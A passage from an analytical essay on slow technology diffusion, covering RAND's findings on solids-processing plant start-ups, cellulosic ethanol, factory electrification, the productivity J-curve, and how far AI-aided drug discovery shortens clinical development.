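N is the number of steps new to commercial use. B is the percentage of the heat and material balances known from earlier plants. These balances are equations for the heat and material entering and leaving each step, and engineers need them to size the equipment. W is the difficulty of handling waste during development, rated from 0 to 5. S is 1 if the plant processes mainly solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases.

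For an imaginary straw-to-ethanol plant with three new steps, a quarter of its balances known and a waste rating of 3, the formula predicts output of about 35% of capacity. A second plant of the same design, built after the first has proved the steps and supplied all the balances, should reach almost 90%. If the owner designs the second plant before the first has run, the three steps still count as new, only a quarter of the balances are known, and the prediction is still about 35%.

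Companies planning a plant normally assumed it would produce 85% to 95% of its capacity. About half of the 43 plants fell short of 85%, and nearly a quarter produced less than half their capacity. The 15 solids plants averaged 49%, against 84% for the other 28, although the solids plants had only slightly more new steps. The biggest difference was that engineers knew roughly a quarter of the heat and mass balances for the solids plants and nearly 70% for the others.

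The formula explained 90% of the variation in output, but it would probably do worse on new plants. The researchers had about 400 items of information on each of only 43 plants, so a few factors could fit well partly by chance. Engineers also rated the waste problems after they knew how each plant had turned out. The companies chose which plants to submit, though RAND asked them not to pick a plant just because it had gone wrong.

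Later studies found the same ranking. Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, reported that newer solids plants performed no better than older ones. Bell (2005), in *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes*, describes Merrow's much larger set of 508 plants, published in 2000. Plants fed with raw solids still did worst, but their typical output had risen to 77% of capacity, from under 40% in Merrow's 1985 figures. Industry may have learned to handle solids better, but Bell, an engineer at DuPont, suggests that the later plants may instead have contained less new technology.

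### Why pilot plants miss trouble with solids

Merrow traced the poor performance of solids plants mainly to physical and mechanical problems, such as blockages and abrasion, and less to chemistry. A chemical reaction that works in a small tank of liquid will usually work in a large one, but solid particles are less predictable. They can lock together and bear weight in a silo, yet trap air on the way out and may then run like a liquid. Their behaviour depends on how earlier steps have crushed, wetted or dried them.

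These problems may not show up at all in small tests. Laboratory staff carry material from one step to the next by hand and dry it on trays, so they never discover that it would jam a conveyor. Even a pilot plant with conveyors may run smoothly, because a small heap of material presses less heavily on the particles at the bottom. Johanson (1988), in *How To Avoid Building A Full Scale Pilot Plant*, lists higher pressure among the reasons processes that look feasible in pilot studies fail at full scale. Johanson proposed measuring how the solids flow under full-scale conditions, which might be cheaper than building a larger pilot plant.

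Faults in such a plant are also hard to fix at the same time. If pretreatment produces an uneven sludge, engineers can't properly adjust the enzyme step that follows. Bell reports that owners often allow extra start-up time for one new step but not for several, because they believe their staff can sort out all the steps at once. If three new steps each take four months to get right and have to be done in order, the start-up takes a year.

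Bell recommends a large pilot plant with all the steps connected, but understands why companies skip it. A pilot plant takes many months and can cost millions of dollars, while investors want a product on the market. Engineers may also be unaware of the research or think they are too good for its averages to apply to them. Companies that skip the pilot plant can easily lose the time they saved during start-up, while a full-sized plant sits idle.

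### Low output and unpaid loans

Suppose an ethanol plant earns $0.6 million a year, after paying for straw and other supplies, for each percentage point of capacity it uses. Its fixed costs are $16 million a year and its loan payments are $20 million, so it needs to run at 60% of capacity to cover both. At 85%, it has $15 million a year to spare. At 49%, the average for the solids-processing plants RAND studied, it is $6.6 million a year short.

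A guaranteed buyer doesn't solve this problem, because the plant has nothing to sell when it isn't running. A higher price could make up for low output, but the increase would have to be large. In RAND's example of a $1.6 billion shale-oil plant, a 15% return required less than $40 a barrel if output averaged 85% of capacity, and more than $60 if it averaged 50%.

A bank that refuses to finance a first plant of this kind may therefore be judging the technology correctly, even if the developer sees the refusal as institutional friction. Banks that lent more freely would have lost money on many of the solids plants RAND studied. A first plant may still be worth subsidizing because later builders can learn from it.

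### Choosing which plants to support

Governments that pay for first plants can err by supporting too few or the wrong ones. Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus (2018), in *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support*, examined this dilemma using 511 demonstration projects in nine areas, including cellulosic biofuels, nuclear power, steel and cement. They recorded each project's date, purpose, size and public share of funding. Hart (2017), in *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*, reports that nearly all the projects in the study with funding data had some public money, and that the median public share was 64%.

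The phrase "technology pork barrel" comes from a 1991 book by Linda Cohen and Roger Noll. They argued that a large project brings jobs to particular districts, whose politicians then defend it however badly it goes. Their main example was the project to build the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee. By Hart's account, it lasted 14 years and cost more than $5 billion, and the reactor was never finished.

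An earlier RAND study, *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* (Baer, Johnson and Merrow), also found that large projects with heavy federal funding were especially prone to difficulty. The funding may not have caused the difficulty. Private investors prefer safer projects, so those that need the most public money are likely to be the riskiest.

Nemet and his colleagues advise governments to treat learning as the main purpose, increase plant size in steps, involve private firms and publish the results. They also want demand for a plant's product to survive a change in market conditions. *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations* (Nemet, 2023) supports the case for small steps with a follow-up study of carbon capture, in which each extra million tonnes of annual capacity raised a project's risk of being stopped or put on hold by nearly 50%. Merrow and his colleagues, by contrast,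 found no link between a plant's size and its output. The two results may be compatible, because Merrow's RAND study looked at plants that had opened, whereas many carbon-capture projects never opened.

Hart's study of 53 American energy demonstrations begun between 2009 and 2011 gives some grounds for optimism. Officials or companies had withdrawn 14 by June 2017, including many of the largest. The law that funded the demonstrations set a spending deadline, which made failing projects easier to stop, although a deadline can also end a project that only needs more time.

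### Cheap oil, uncertain policy and the second plant

Defenders of cellulosic ethanol reply that its support was never steady enough for a fair trial. Investors had to guess each year's requirement, and Harvard's Belfer Center cited the EPA's annual revisions when discussing federal policy uncertainty. The Congressional Research Service (2022) listed limited federal assistance among the reasons the United States missed its renewable fuel targets, along with infrastructure, technological development and the lack of cellulosic fuel.

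But the shortage partly caused the uncertainty. The EPA cut the 2010 requirement by more than 90% because there were too few plants to meet it. Investors could see from the start that the law allowed such cuts, so the shortage and the uncertainty probably made each other worse.

Cheap oil also hurt cellulosic ethanol, because ethanol competes with petrol. The waiver credit partly offset this, since the legal formula raises the credit's price when petrol gets cheaper. The price rose from 49 cents in 2014 to $2.00 in 2017, too late to help a company that had needed a loan in 2014.

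Cellulosic ethanol also struggled in Europe, under different rules. *Dynamics of the European demand for lignocellulosic 2G ethanol* describes a single commercial plant, run by Beta Renewables in Italy, with less than 1% of Europe's ethanol capacity. Pretreatment and some other steps still needed improvement, and the fuel could not compete on cost without support. Technical problems occurred under both sets of policies, which suggests that American politics was not the only obstacle. But Europe's market also depended on government quotas, so the comparison doesn't rule out policy as a cause.

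The plants RAND studied are better evidence that know-how was missing, because established private firms had paid for them and they still ran badly when they used solids and unproven steps. However, those plants did not make ethanol from straw, and national fuel volumes can't show whether equipment problems or a lack of financing stopped a particular ethanol plant. The mandate shows more clearly that promised demand was not enough to get the fuel produced on schedule.

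That schedule left little time for learning. In RAND's sample, planning, engineering, construction and start-up together took an average of 65 months, not counting research. If these stages did not overlap, a company that began planning when the law passed in December 2007 would have finished start-up in about May 2013. By then the law called for a billion gallons a year, according to the National Chicken Council's *Renewable Fuel Standards (RFS) Volumes*.

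If the company ran its first plant for a year before planning a second, the second would have been ready in about October 2019, when the volume required by law was 8.5 billion gallons. Merrow considered it "extremely imprudent" to start designing a second plant before the first had proved itself. To meet the legal requirements, the industry would have had to build dozens of plants before it had learned from the first.

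## Electric motors and the rebuilding of factories

Cellulosic ethanol plants struggled partly because their equipment was unreliable, but electric motors worked well from the 1880s. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable direct-current motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, 12 years after the first motor driven by a generator. By late 1886, 250 of them were running in American cities. Yet American factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the economic historian Warren Devine followed the change through the engineering journals of the time.

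### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In a factory of about 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from these line shafts to the machines, usually by way of shorter shafts. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. All the shafts turned all day, even if most of the machines were idle, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

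The first factories to use electric power replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. At Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement of a textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver but did not change how the work inside was done.

During the 1890s some engineers divided the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. With group drive, one department could work overtime without turning the shafts in all the others, and a builder could put workshops in wings at right angles to the main building. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

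Unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, did away with the shafts. Managers could now place machines in the order of the work and move one without stopping the rest. Overhead cranes could run where the shafts and belts had been. David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, which made lighter buildings possible, and that new factories were more likely to have a single storey. The US Government Printing Office fitted in 40 more presses without adding floor area.

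In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive had often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Enthusiasts had supplied many of these figures, and nobody had run a controlled comparison. Still, the reported gains are so much larger than the fuel savings that reorganisation would be the main benefit even if the figures were considerably exaggerated.

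### When the gains arrived

The table shows shares of the horsepower driving factory machinery, from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The last column uses his index of output per hour worked.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 78% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 15% |
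| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 72% |

Some lag is to be expected even if every motor brings the same benefit from its first day. Let s be the share of output that factories make by a new method, and x the fraction it takes off the cost. If the old cost is 1, the average cost is 1 − xs, and productivity grows at the rate

x(ds/dt)/(1 − xs)

If adoption (s) follows an S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the denominator keeps shrinking as s grows. The economic historian Paul David similarly argues in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) that the largest gains should not be expected early in the spread of a cost-saving technology.

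But this arithmetic can't explain the surge of the 1920s. The electric share rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and by 25 in the 1920s. If x had stayed at 25%, productivity would have risen by about 8% in each decade. Either each motor became far more useful after 1919 or something else raised productivity too.

Unit drive would explain why motors became more useful, but nobody collected comprehensive statistics on drive systems, so Devine uses indirect evidence to date the shift from group to unit drive to the 1920s. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and a 1928 textbook described only a trend towards building motors into machine tools. Factory horsepower relative to capital stayed roughly level for thirty years, then rose by 36% between 1919 and 1929. This fits a shift to unit drive, which often needed five to seven times the motor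 capacity of group drive because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, whereas the machines in a group rarely peaked together.

The best-known estimate of the effect on productivity comes from David (1990). Total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Comparing industries, David found that the growth of secondary motors accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration. He compared computers with electric motors to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity, and other writers have since extended the comparison to artificial intelligence.

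David uses secondary motors as a proxy for unit drive because he takes them to be the motors that drove tools on the factory floor. But Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, define them as motors running on electricity that the factory generated itself. Such a motor might have driven one lathe or a whole group. The estimate of half is also a correlation, and industries that bought many motors may have been modernising in other ways, so it is a rough figure for electrification together with whatever usually accompanied it.

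### What else had to change

Cheap power from outside the factory came fairly late. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and for 57% in 1919. Steam turbines had made large power stations cheaper, and alternating current had made it economical to send power over long distances. By David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates, power in 1920 cost about a fifth of what it had in 1902. State regulation also helped by largely freeing the utilities from town governments, which made it easier to raise capital for regional networks.

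Old buildings delayed the change further, because a factory designed around shafts could run profitably for decades. Suppose a new electric factory saves $15 of labour on each unit of output but costs $20 a unit in interest and depreciation. An owner with a sound old factory keeps it, since he has already paid for it. An owner who has to build anyway pays roughly $20 a unit for either design and chooses the electric one. If wages rise by half, the labour saving grows to $22.50 and the first owner rebuilds too.

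Something like this happened after the First World War. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mainly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Investment was also high in the 1920s, so many firms were building new plants. Some owners kept line shafts much longer, and a shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn them in 1962.

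The machines also needed redesigning, because toolmakers had built them for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. That mattered less once factories bought more specialised machines, each working within a narrow range of speeds.

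Many firms also lacked people who knew how to use the motors well. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free. Devine explains that productivity gains from unit drive depended on applying it intelligently. Electrified plants were easily disrupted, so employers had more reason to keep reliable, experienced workers. David and Wright nevertheless treat the change in the labour market as largely separate from electrification, and think the 1920s were exceptional because the two coincided.

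Managers were slow to recognize the main benefits of electric motors. In the 1890s salesmen promised savings on coal, and manufacturers judged motors on that basis. Those who installed them found other, larger savings that nobody had promised. By 1901 the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works was saying that he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

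The motor itself had a great deal of slack, in the sense used for the imaginary battery. A better motor in 1895 would have done little to bring forward the surge of the 1920s, because factories would still have lacked cheap power, suitable machines and a reason to rebuild. Cheaper power in 1895 might have brought the surge forward by several years, though probably not by all 25.

Evidence from abroad makes the American case look less typical. Ristuccia and Solomou collected figures on electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general rise in productivity growth as electricity spread. Among 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the link between electricity use and output per worker was at most moderate and often weak. They conclude that the gains from electric power varied too much between countries and industries to support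 a general rule.

Those countries may not have electrified enough. By Ristuccia and Solomou's own figures, they used about as much electricity per worker in the mid-1930s as the United States had in 1920, just as its surge was beginning. They also had less reason to electrify quickly. British manufacturers paid roughly 50% more for electricity than American ones in 1935, and labour was cheaper relative to power in all four countries than in the United States.

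### The queue for grid connections

New power plants now often have to wait to connect to the grid. An American developer must apply for a connection, and the grid operator then studies how the plant would affect the network and which lines need strengthening. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey, *Queued Up*, found nearly 2,300 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage waiting at the end of 2024, well above the capacity of all existing American power plants. Plants that opened in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from application to operation, up from less than two for those that opened in 2008.

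The size of the queue overstates the problem, because developers submit speculative applications and withdraw most of them. Withdrawals still cause delay, since the operator may have to repeat its studies for the remaining projects.

Fervo's geothermal plant in Utah is a current example. In 2026, its grid connection rights covered only about four-fifths of the planned 500 megawatts. Unless the company gets more rights by 2028, it may be unable to deliver the rest of the power, even if it drills quickly.

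### French cotton mills

Reorganisation can take decades even when a factory is new and already has power. Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer studied such a case in their 2024 article *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*. French workers had spun cotton by hand at home. The new spinning machines required them to work in a factory, and few people in France knew how to lay out or run one.

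The three economists gathered records of individual plants from French archives for the early 1800s and around 1840. At first the mechanized mills differed widely in productivity, and many were far less productive than the best mills despite using the same basic technology. By the second period, most of the very unproductive mills had disappeared, which drove much of the industry's productivity growth. Newer mills had adopted better ways of organising the work.

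Competition can also drive out weak mills without anyone having learned much, so the same economists compared cotton with metalworking and paper-making. Firms in these two industries also adopted new technology, but they already worked in plants and had less to reorganise. Their productivity growth did not come from the loss of a large group of very unproductive plants. This makes learning the more likely explanation for cotton, although three industries are a small sample.

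The French mills are closer to a test of missing production know-how than American electrification is. Their owners lacked mainly the knowledge of how to run a factory, which they could get only by trying or by copying a mill that had already succeeded.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money before it brings any return, and ordinary statistics measure the cost better than the benefit. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces $100,000 of goods a week. It moves 10 of them to redesigning the work around a new machine, and output drops to $90,000. Measured productivity has fallen by 10%, although the 10 workers are developing a better way of working. If output later rises to $115,000 with the same 100 workers, the improvement will look sudden in the statistics, even though the firm had already paid for it through the earlier loss of output.

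Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery in their 2021 article *The Productivity J-Curve*. They used stock-market values to estimate how much unrecorded investment in skills, software and organisation had accompanied American spending on computers. After including this investment, they estimated that total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The estimate depends on investors having valued those assets correctly. People can also use the theory to excuse almost any disappointing technology, since they can always say the benefits are still to come.

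Data on individual firms provide a stricter test. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a 2025 working paper by Kristina McElheran and three colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted artificial intelligence became less productive in the short run, by a little over one percentage point. The estimated loss was much larger after adjusting for the fact that firms expecting to gain were more likely to adopt. Older firms lost the most, as one would expect if established routines are hard to change. Early adopters tended to grow faster later.

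This fits the J-curve, but the later growth is weaker evidence for it than the dip, because firms that adopt early may be better managed anyway. The data end in 2021, so they mostly cover uses such as inspecting parts by camera and predicting breakdowns. Software that needs less reorganisation might produce a smaller dip.

### Tractors and the case against friction

Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argue that slow adoption needs no such explanation. Their 2014 article *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* concerns American tractors, which took from about 1910 to 1960 to replace horses. In their model, farmers already know everything relevant and can borrow freely, and each uses the cheapest combination of horses, tractors and labour.

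The model still produces slow adoption, close to the actual pace. Early tractors were poor and improved for decades. Farm wages were low between the wars, so farmers had little to gain by saving labour until wages rose steeply in the 1940s. A farmer who kept his horses in 1925 may have chosen correctly.

One weakness of the model is that it takes the improvement in tractors as given. Part of that improvement presumably came from manufacturers building tractors and seeing how they performed on farms. If so, learning still caused part of the delay, but in the factory rather than on the farm. A good fit to one national adoption curve also does not rule out other explanations, since models with learning or scarce credit can produce a slow S-shaped curve too.

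A better test is to compare adopters who face the same prices. If Manuelli and Seshadri are right, farms of similar size and type that pay the same wages should buy tractors at about the same time and run them about equally well. If know-how is scarce, adoption should spread from places where someone has already succeeded, and the first users should do worse than later ones with the same machine. If credit is the obstacle, a new local bank should raise purchases even when wages and tractors stay the same.

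By this test, French cotton spinning supports learning as a cause of delay, because mills with similar machines performed so differently. The survival of old American factories is not evidence of friction, because their owners may have correctly calculated that rebuilding was not worth the money, as in the example of the $15 saving. Electricity prices fell and wages rose at about the right time to make rebuilding worthwhile.

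The engineers' accounts, by contrast, suggest that manufacturers underestimated the benefits of electric motors. Some bought them to save coal and then discovered much larger gains, and some of those who didn't buy must have underestimated the gains too. Determining how much this mattered would require records of which factories had unit drive, when they installed it and how their output changed afterwards.

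## AI-designed drugs and the stages they shorten

Compared with electric motors, drug development is a more direct test of how much time faster design saves. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps chemists find promising molecules much sooner, but patients take just as long to respond to treatment.

A drug developer usually starts by choosing a target, most often a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, and the one they pick is called the candidate. The developer tests the candidate's safety in animals, then runs three phases of human trials. In phase 1, investigators check the candidate's safety in a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers. In phase 2 they look for a benefit in patients, and in phase 3 they try to confirm it in a larger group.

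The table gives round, illustrative figures for a typical drug. The last column is the share of drugs entering a stage that get through it.

| Stage | Years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and finding a molecule | 4 | – |
| Animal safety tests | 1 | – |
| Phase 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Phase 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 60% |
| Approval | 1 | 90% |

The whole path takes 12 years, and 10.8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. If AI cuts discovery, the first stage, from 4 years to 1.5, the path shortens by 21%. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years, making the path at most 1.5 times as fast. Trials can take longer than the table shows. The economist Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, puts them at more than ten years per drug. With ten years of trials, the same cut in discovery time would shorten the path by only 16%.

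### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients within three to four years. The company's software picked the target, the protein TNIK, which researchers had studied mainly in cancer, and then generated molecules to block it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from target to candidate took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the industry average as 2.5 to 4 years from the start of a project to a candidate, which would mean a saving of one to two and a half years. The company made this comparison itself, and the two periods may not start at quite the same point. It puts the time from the start of a project to the first human tests at 30 months.

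After phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers (78 in the main trial), a phase 2a trial ran at 22 sites in China from June 2023 to August 2024. Investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to 12 weeks of placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 11 to 186) and fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 on placebo (−116 to 76).

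These results are encouraging but weak. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference between the groups of 119 ml, with a 95% interval from −11 to 248 ml, so chance could still explain it. The measurements were also noisy. One placebo patient's reading changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of the trial, and an error of that size in one patient moves the placebo group's average by 35 ml. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators called for longer trials in a larger and more varied group of patients. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

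The first phase 3 patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, so in the second half of 2029 at the earliest. By the company's 30-month figure, the project must have begun before the end of 2020. Even on Xu's schedule, it would therefore take more than eight and a half years from the start of the project to approval.

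Recruitment will take up much of the remaining time. In phase 2a, each site enrolled about one patient every three months. At that rate, 47 centres would need 19 months to find 320 patients, and the last of them would finish treatment 52 weeks later. Faster recruitment could save more than a year, but it would not shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

Twenty-five months passed between the last phase 2a patient finishing and the first phase 3 patient starting, longer than the 18 months it took to get from target to candidate. Some of that time probably went to analysis, planning, talks with regulators and raising money. Closing most of this gap could have saved about as much time as AI did, though a drug for a chronic disease may deserve a longer review than the three weeks one Covid vaccine developer took between phases.

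### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The best-known estimate of success rates comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), which found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's past average. By December 2023 only 24 molecules had completed phase 1, and 21 of them had succeeded, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. With so few molecules, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 68% to 97%. Some may have been existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and these would be more likely to prove safe.

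In phase 2 the success rate was only about 40%, close to the past average, and the sample was even smaller. A drug can pass phase 1 by being safe and well absorbed, which depends mostly on the molecule. Phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. AI therefore seems to have improved the design of molecules more than the choice of targets.

Many more drugs have entered trials since. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 drugs from 63 companies, and 60 of the drugs had completed phase 1. The count does not show how many succeeded, so it cannot be used to test the earlier estimate. IntuitionLabs also lists several failures. DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, began its trial in January 2020, and its developer dropped it two years later. BEN-2293 failed to show a benefit in 2023,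 and Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in 2025 after the treatment killed two patients.

No drug generally described as AI-designed appears to have won approval by September 2026. This depends partly on what counts as AI-designed, because the FDA does not record whether a developer used AI. The closest to approval is probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

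BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over two and a half times the rate for an existing pill. Both pills block the same protein, so developers already knew the target worked. The result is good evidence for the molecule's design, but little evidence of AI's ability to choose targets. Psoriasis drugs are also quick to test. Takeda measured the main results after 16 weeks, less than a third of the time each patient will spend in rentosertib's phase 3 trial.

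### Why fewer failures could save more time

At the success rates in the first table, developers must trial about nine drugs for each one approved. If better targets doubled the overall chance of success, developers would need to trial fewer than five, but no single trial would be shorter. The next table assumes that the whole improvement comes in phase 2, where success rises from 40% to 80%, and that each phase consists of one trial.

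| Trials per approved drug | Phase 2 success 40% | Phase 2 success 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| Phase 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Phase 3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Total | 15.7 | 8.8 |

The total falls by 44%, slightly less than half, because developers still run as many phase 3 trials for each approval.

Fewer failures can also shorten the wait for a drug. Suppose a firm has plenty of candidates ready for one disease but tests them one at a time. The average candidate spends 2.7 years in trials and review, since most drop out early, and the firm waits an average of 25 years for an approval. If the phase 2 success rate doubled, the average candidate would spend 3.4 years in trials and review, but the firm would need only about half as many candidates and would wait 16 years. That saves nine years, compared with 2.5 from faster discovery. Raising only the phase 1 success rate, from 50% to the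 87.5% in Jayatunga's sample, would save about four years.

The example exaggerates the time saved when many firms are working on a disease, because they can test several drugs at once. Failures then add more expense than delay. But drugs aimed at the same wrong target tend to fail together, so testing ten of them at once may bring a treatment no closer than testing one. The reactor fuel particles in Capsule 1 similarly failed together under the same faulty conditions.

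Software that predicted failures before trials began could bring a similar saving, provided it did not also reject good drugs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes one such program, inClinico, which the company uses to predict and improve trial outcomes. So far, the phase 2 results show no sign that AI has achieved the larger saving.

### Where physical testing sets the pace

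Oettl's model, developed with Ajay Agrawal and John McHale, divides research into four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing something and testing it. For a drug, the question is which target to pursue and the idea is a mechanism for acting on it. Design means finding one molecule among roughly 10⁶⁰ possibilities, and testing means clinical trials. Research productivity, ω, is the product of productivity at each stage:

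ω = α × β × γ × δ

Oettl argues that by transforming design, AI has moved the bottleneck in drug development to testing. Similarly, AI can lay out a circuit in hours instead of months, but a factory still has to make the chip and engineers have to check its reliability. In software, almost every stage takes place on a computer, so an AI system can go from idea to test and back thousands of times without waiting for anything physical.

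But the formula alone doesn't produce a bottleneck, because doubling γ doubles ω no matter how low δ is. Multiplying makes sense for success rates, since a drug has to pass every stage, but the durations of successive stages add up, which limits the gain from faster design.

Oettl also lists three conditions under which AI does best: a huge number of possibilities, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a way to simulate it. Designing molecules often meets all three, because chemists can measure or calculate how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Choosing a target is harder, because the real objective is for patients to get better and the most relevant data come from human trials. Slow trials may therefore also limit how quickly AI can learn to choose better targets, which would help explain why phase 1 results have improved more than phase 2 results.

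### Animal tests and faster approval

American regulators have tried to shorten some of the other stages. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for antibody drugs and eventually other drugs, replacing them with methods such as computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue. By Insilico's figures, about 12 months passed between choosing a candidate and first testing it in humans, and animal studies were only part of that work. Removing the whole year would shorten a 12-year path by only 8%. If the new methods missed toxic drugs that animal tests would have caught, more drugs would fail in phase 1 and some of the saving would disappear. Drugs that skipped animal tests under the plan have had little time to get through trials, so their success rates are still unknown.

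In June 2025 the FDA also introduced vouchers that promise selected drugs a review of one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The agency sometimes approves drugs early by other routes. *Early FDA wins* (Carey, 2026) reports that it approved the ovarian cancer drug Lifyorli nearly four months ahead of schedule. Four months is less than 3% of a 12-year path, but it matters a great deal to dying patients.

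Accepting a smaller or simpler trial can save more. In September 2026 the FDA approved lirafugratinib for a rare bile duct cancer based on a trial with 116 patients and no comparison group (FDA, 2026). Elevar Therapeutics (2026) had announced its application less than eight months earlier, citing a surrogate endpoint, the share of patients whose tumours responded. Regulators accepted such evidence for some cancers long before 2025, so this approval does not show the effect of a new rule. The approach would also be hard to apply to rentosertib. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, but lung capacity varies so much between measurements that investigators could easily mistake noise for a benefit without a placebo group.

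## Why the main cause differs between technologies

Money took years off the development of Covid-19 vaccines but could not make cellulosic ethanol plants run properly. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by features of the technologies. Most of their evidence concerns energy and measures how fast costs fall or sales grow, so it is more useful for understanding production know-how than testing time.

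### Complexity and customization

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and proposed two features to explain why the rates differ. The first is design complexity, which comes from the number of parts in a product and how closely they depend on one another. The second is the need for customization, which is how far the maker has to adapt the product to each place or customer.

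In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with the journalist David Roberts, Schmidt judges a technology's complexity by whether changing one component forces changes in others, and whether engineers know what those changes should be. For example, a phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but a wind turbine with longer blades may eventually fall apart unless engineers redesign the rest of it.

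Malhotra and Schmidt expect costs to fall fastest for products that are both simple and standardized, such as solar modules. They expect the slowest progress from anything very complex or heavily customized, such as nuclear plants or retrofits of old buildings. Wind turbines and rooftop solar systems come in between.

Complexity slows learning partly because engineers can try an improvement to a large plant only when they build the next one, which may be years later. But some complexity in the manufacturing process seems to help. A solar module has few parts but takes hundreds of steps to make, and each step is a chance to save money. A stone axe takes about five steps, so even automation could not make it dramatically cheaper.

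The scheme is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The review compared 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's institute. The scheme has nine categories, from three levels of complexity and three of customization, so most can have only one or two examples. Malhotra and Schmidt also call for a more systematic and replicable way to rate technologies on both features.

### Small units and large ones

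Unit size is easier to measure. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compares energy technologies, from small household devices to power stations, using each unit's size in megawatts or its cost in dollars. R² in the table is the share of the variation between technologies that unit size or cost accounts for.

| Measure | Technologies with smaller units | R² |
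|---|---|---|
| Time to go from 1% to 50% of the market | Shorter | 0.22 |
| Cost reduction per doubling of total capacity | Larger | 0.33 |
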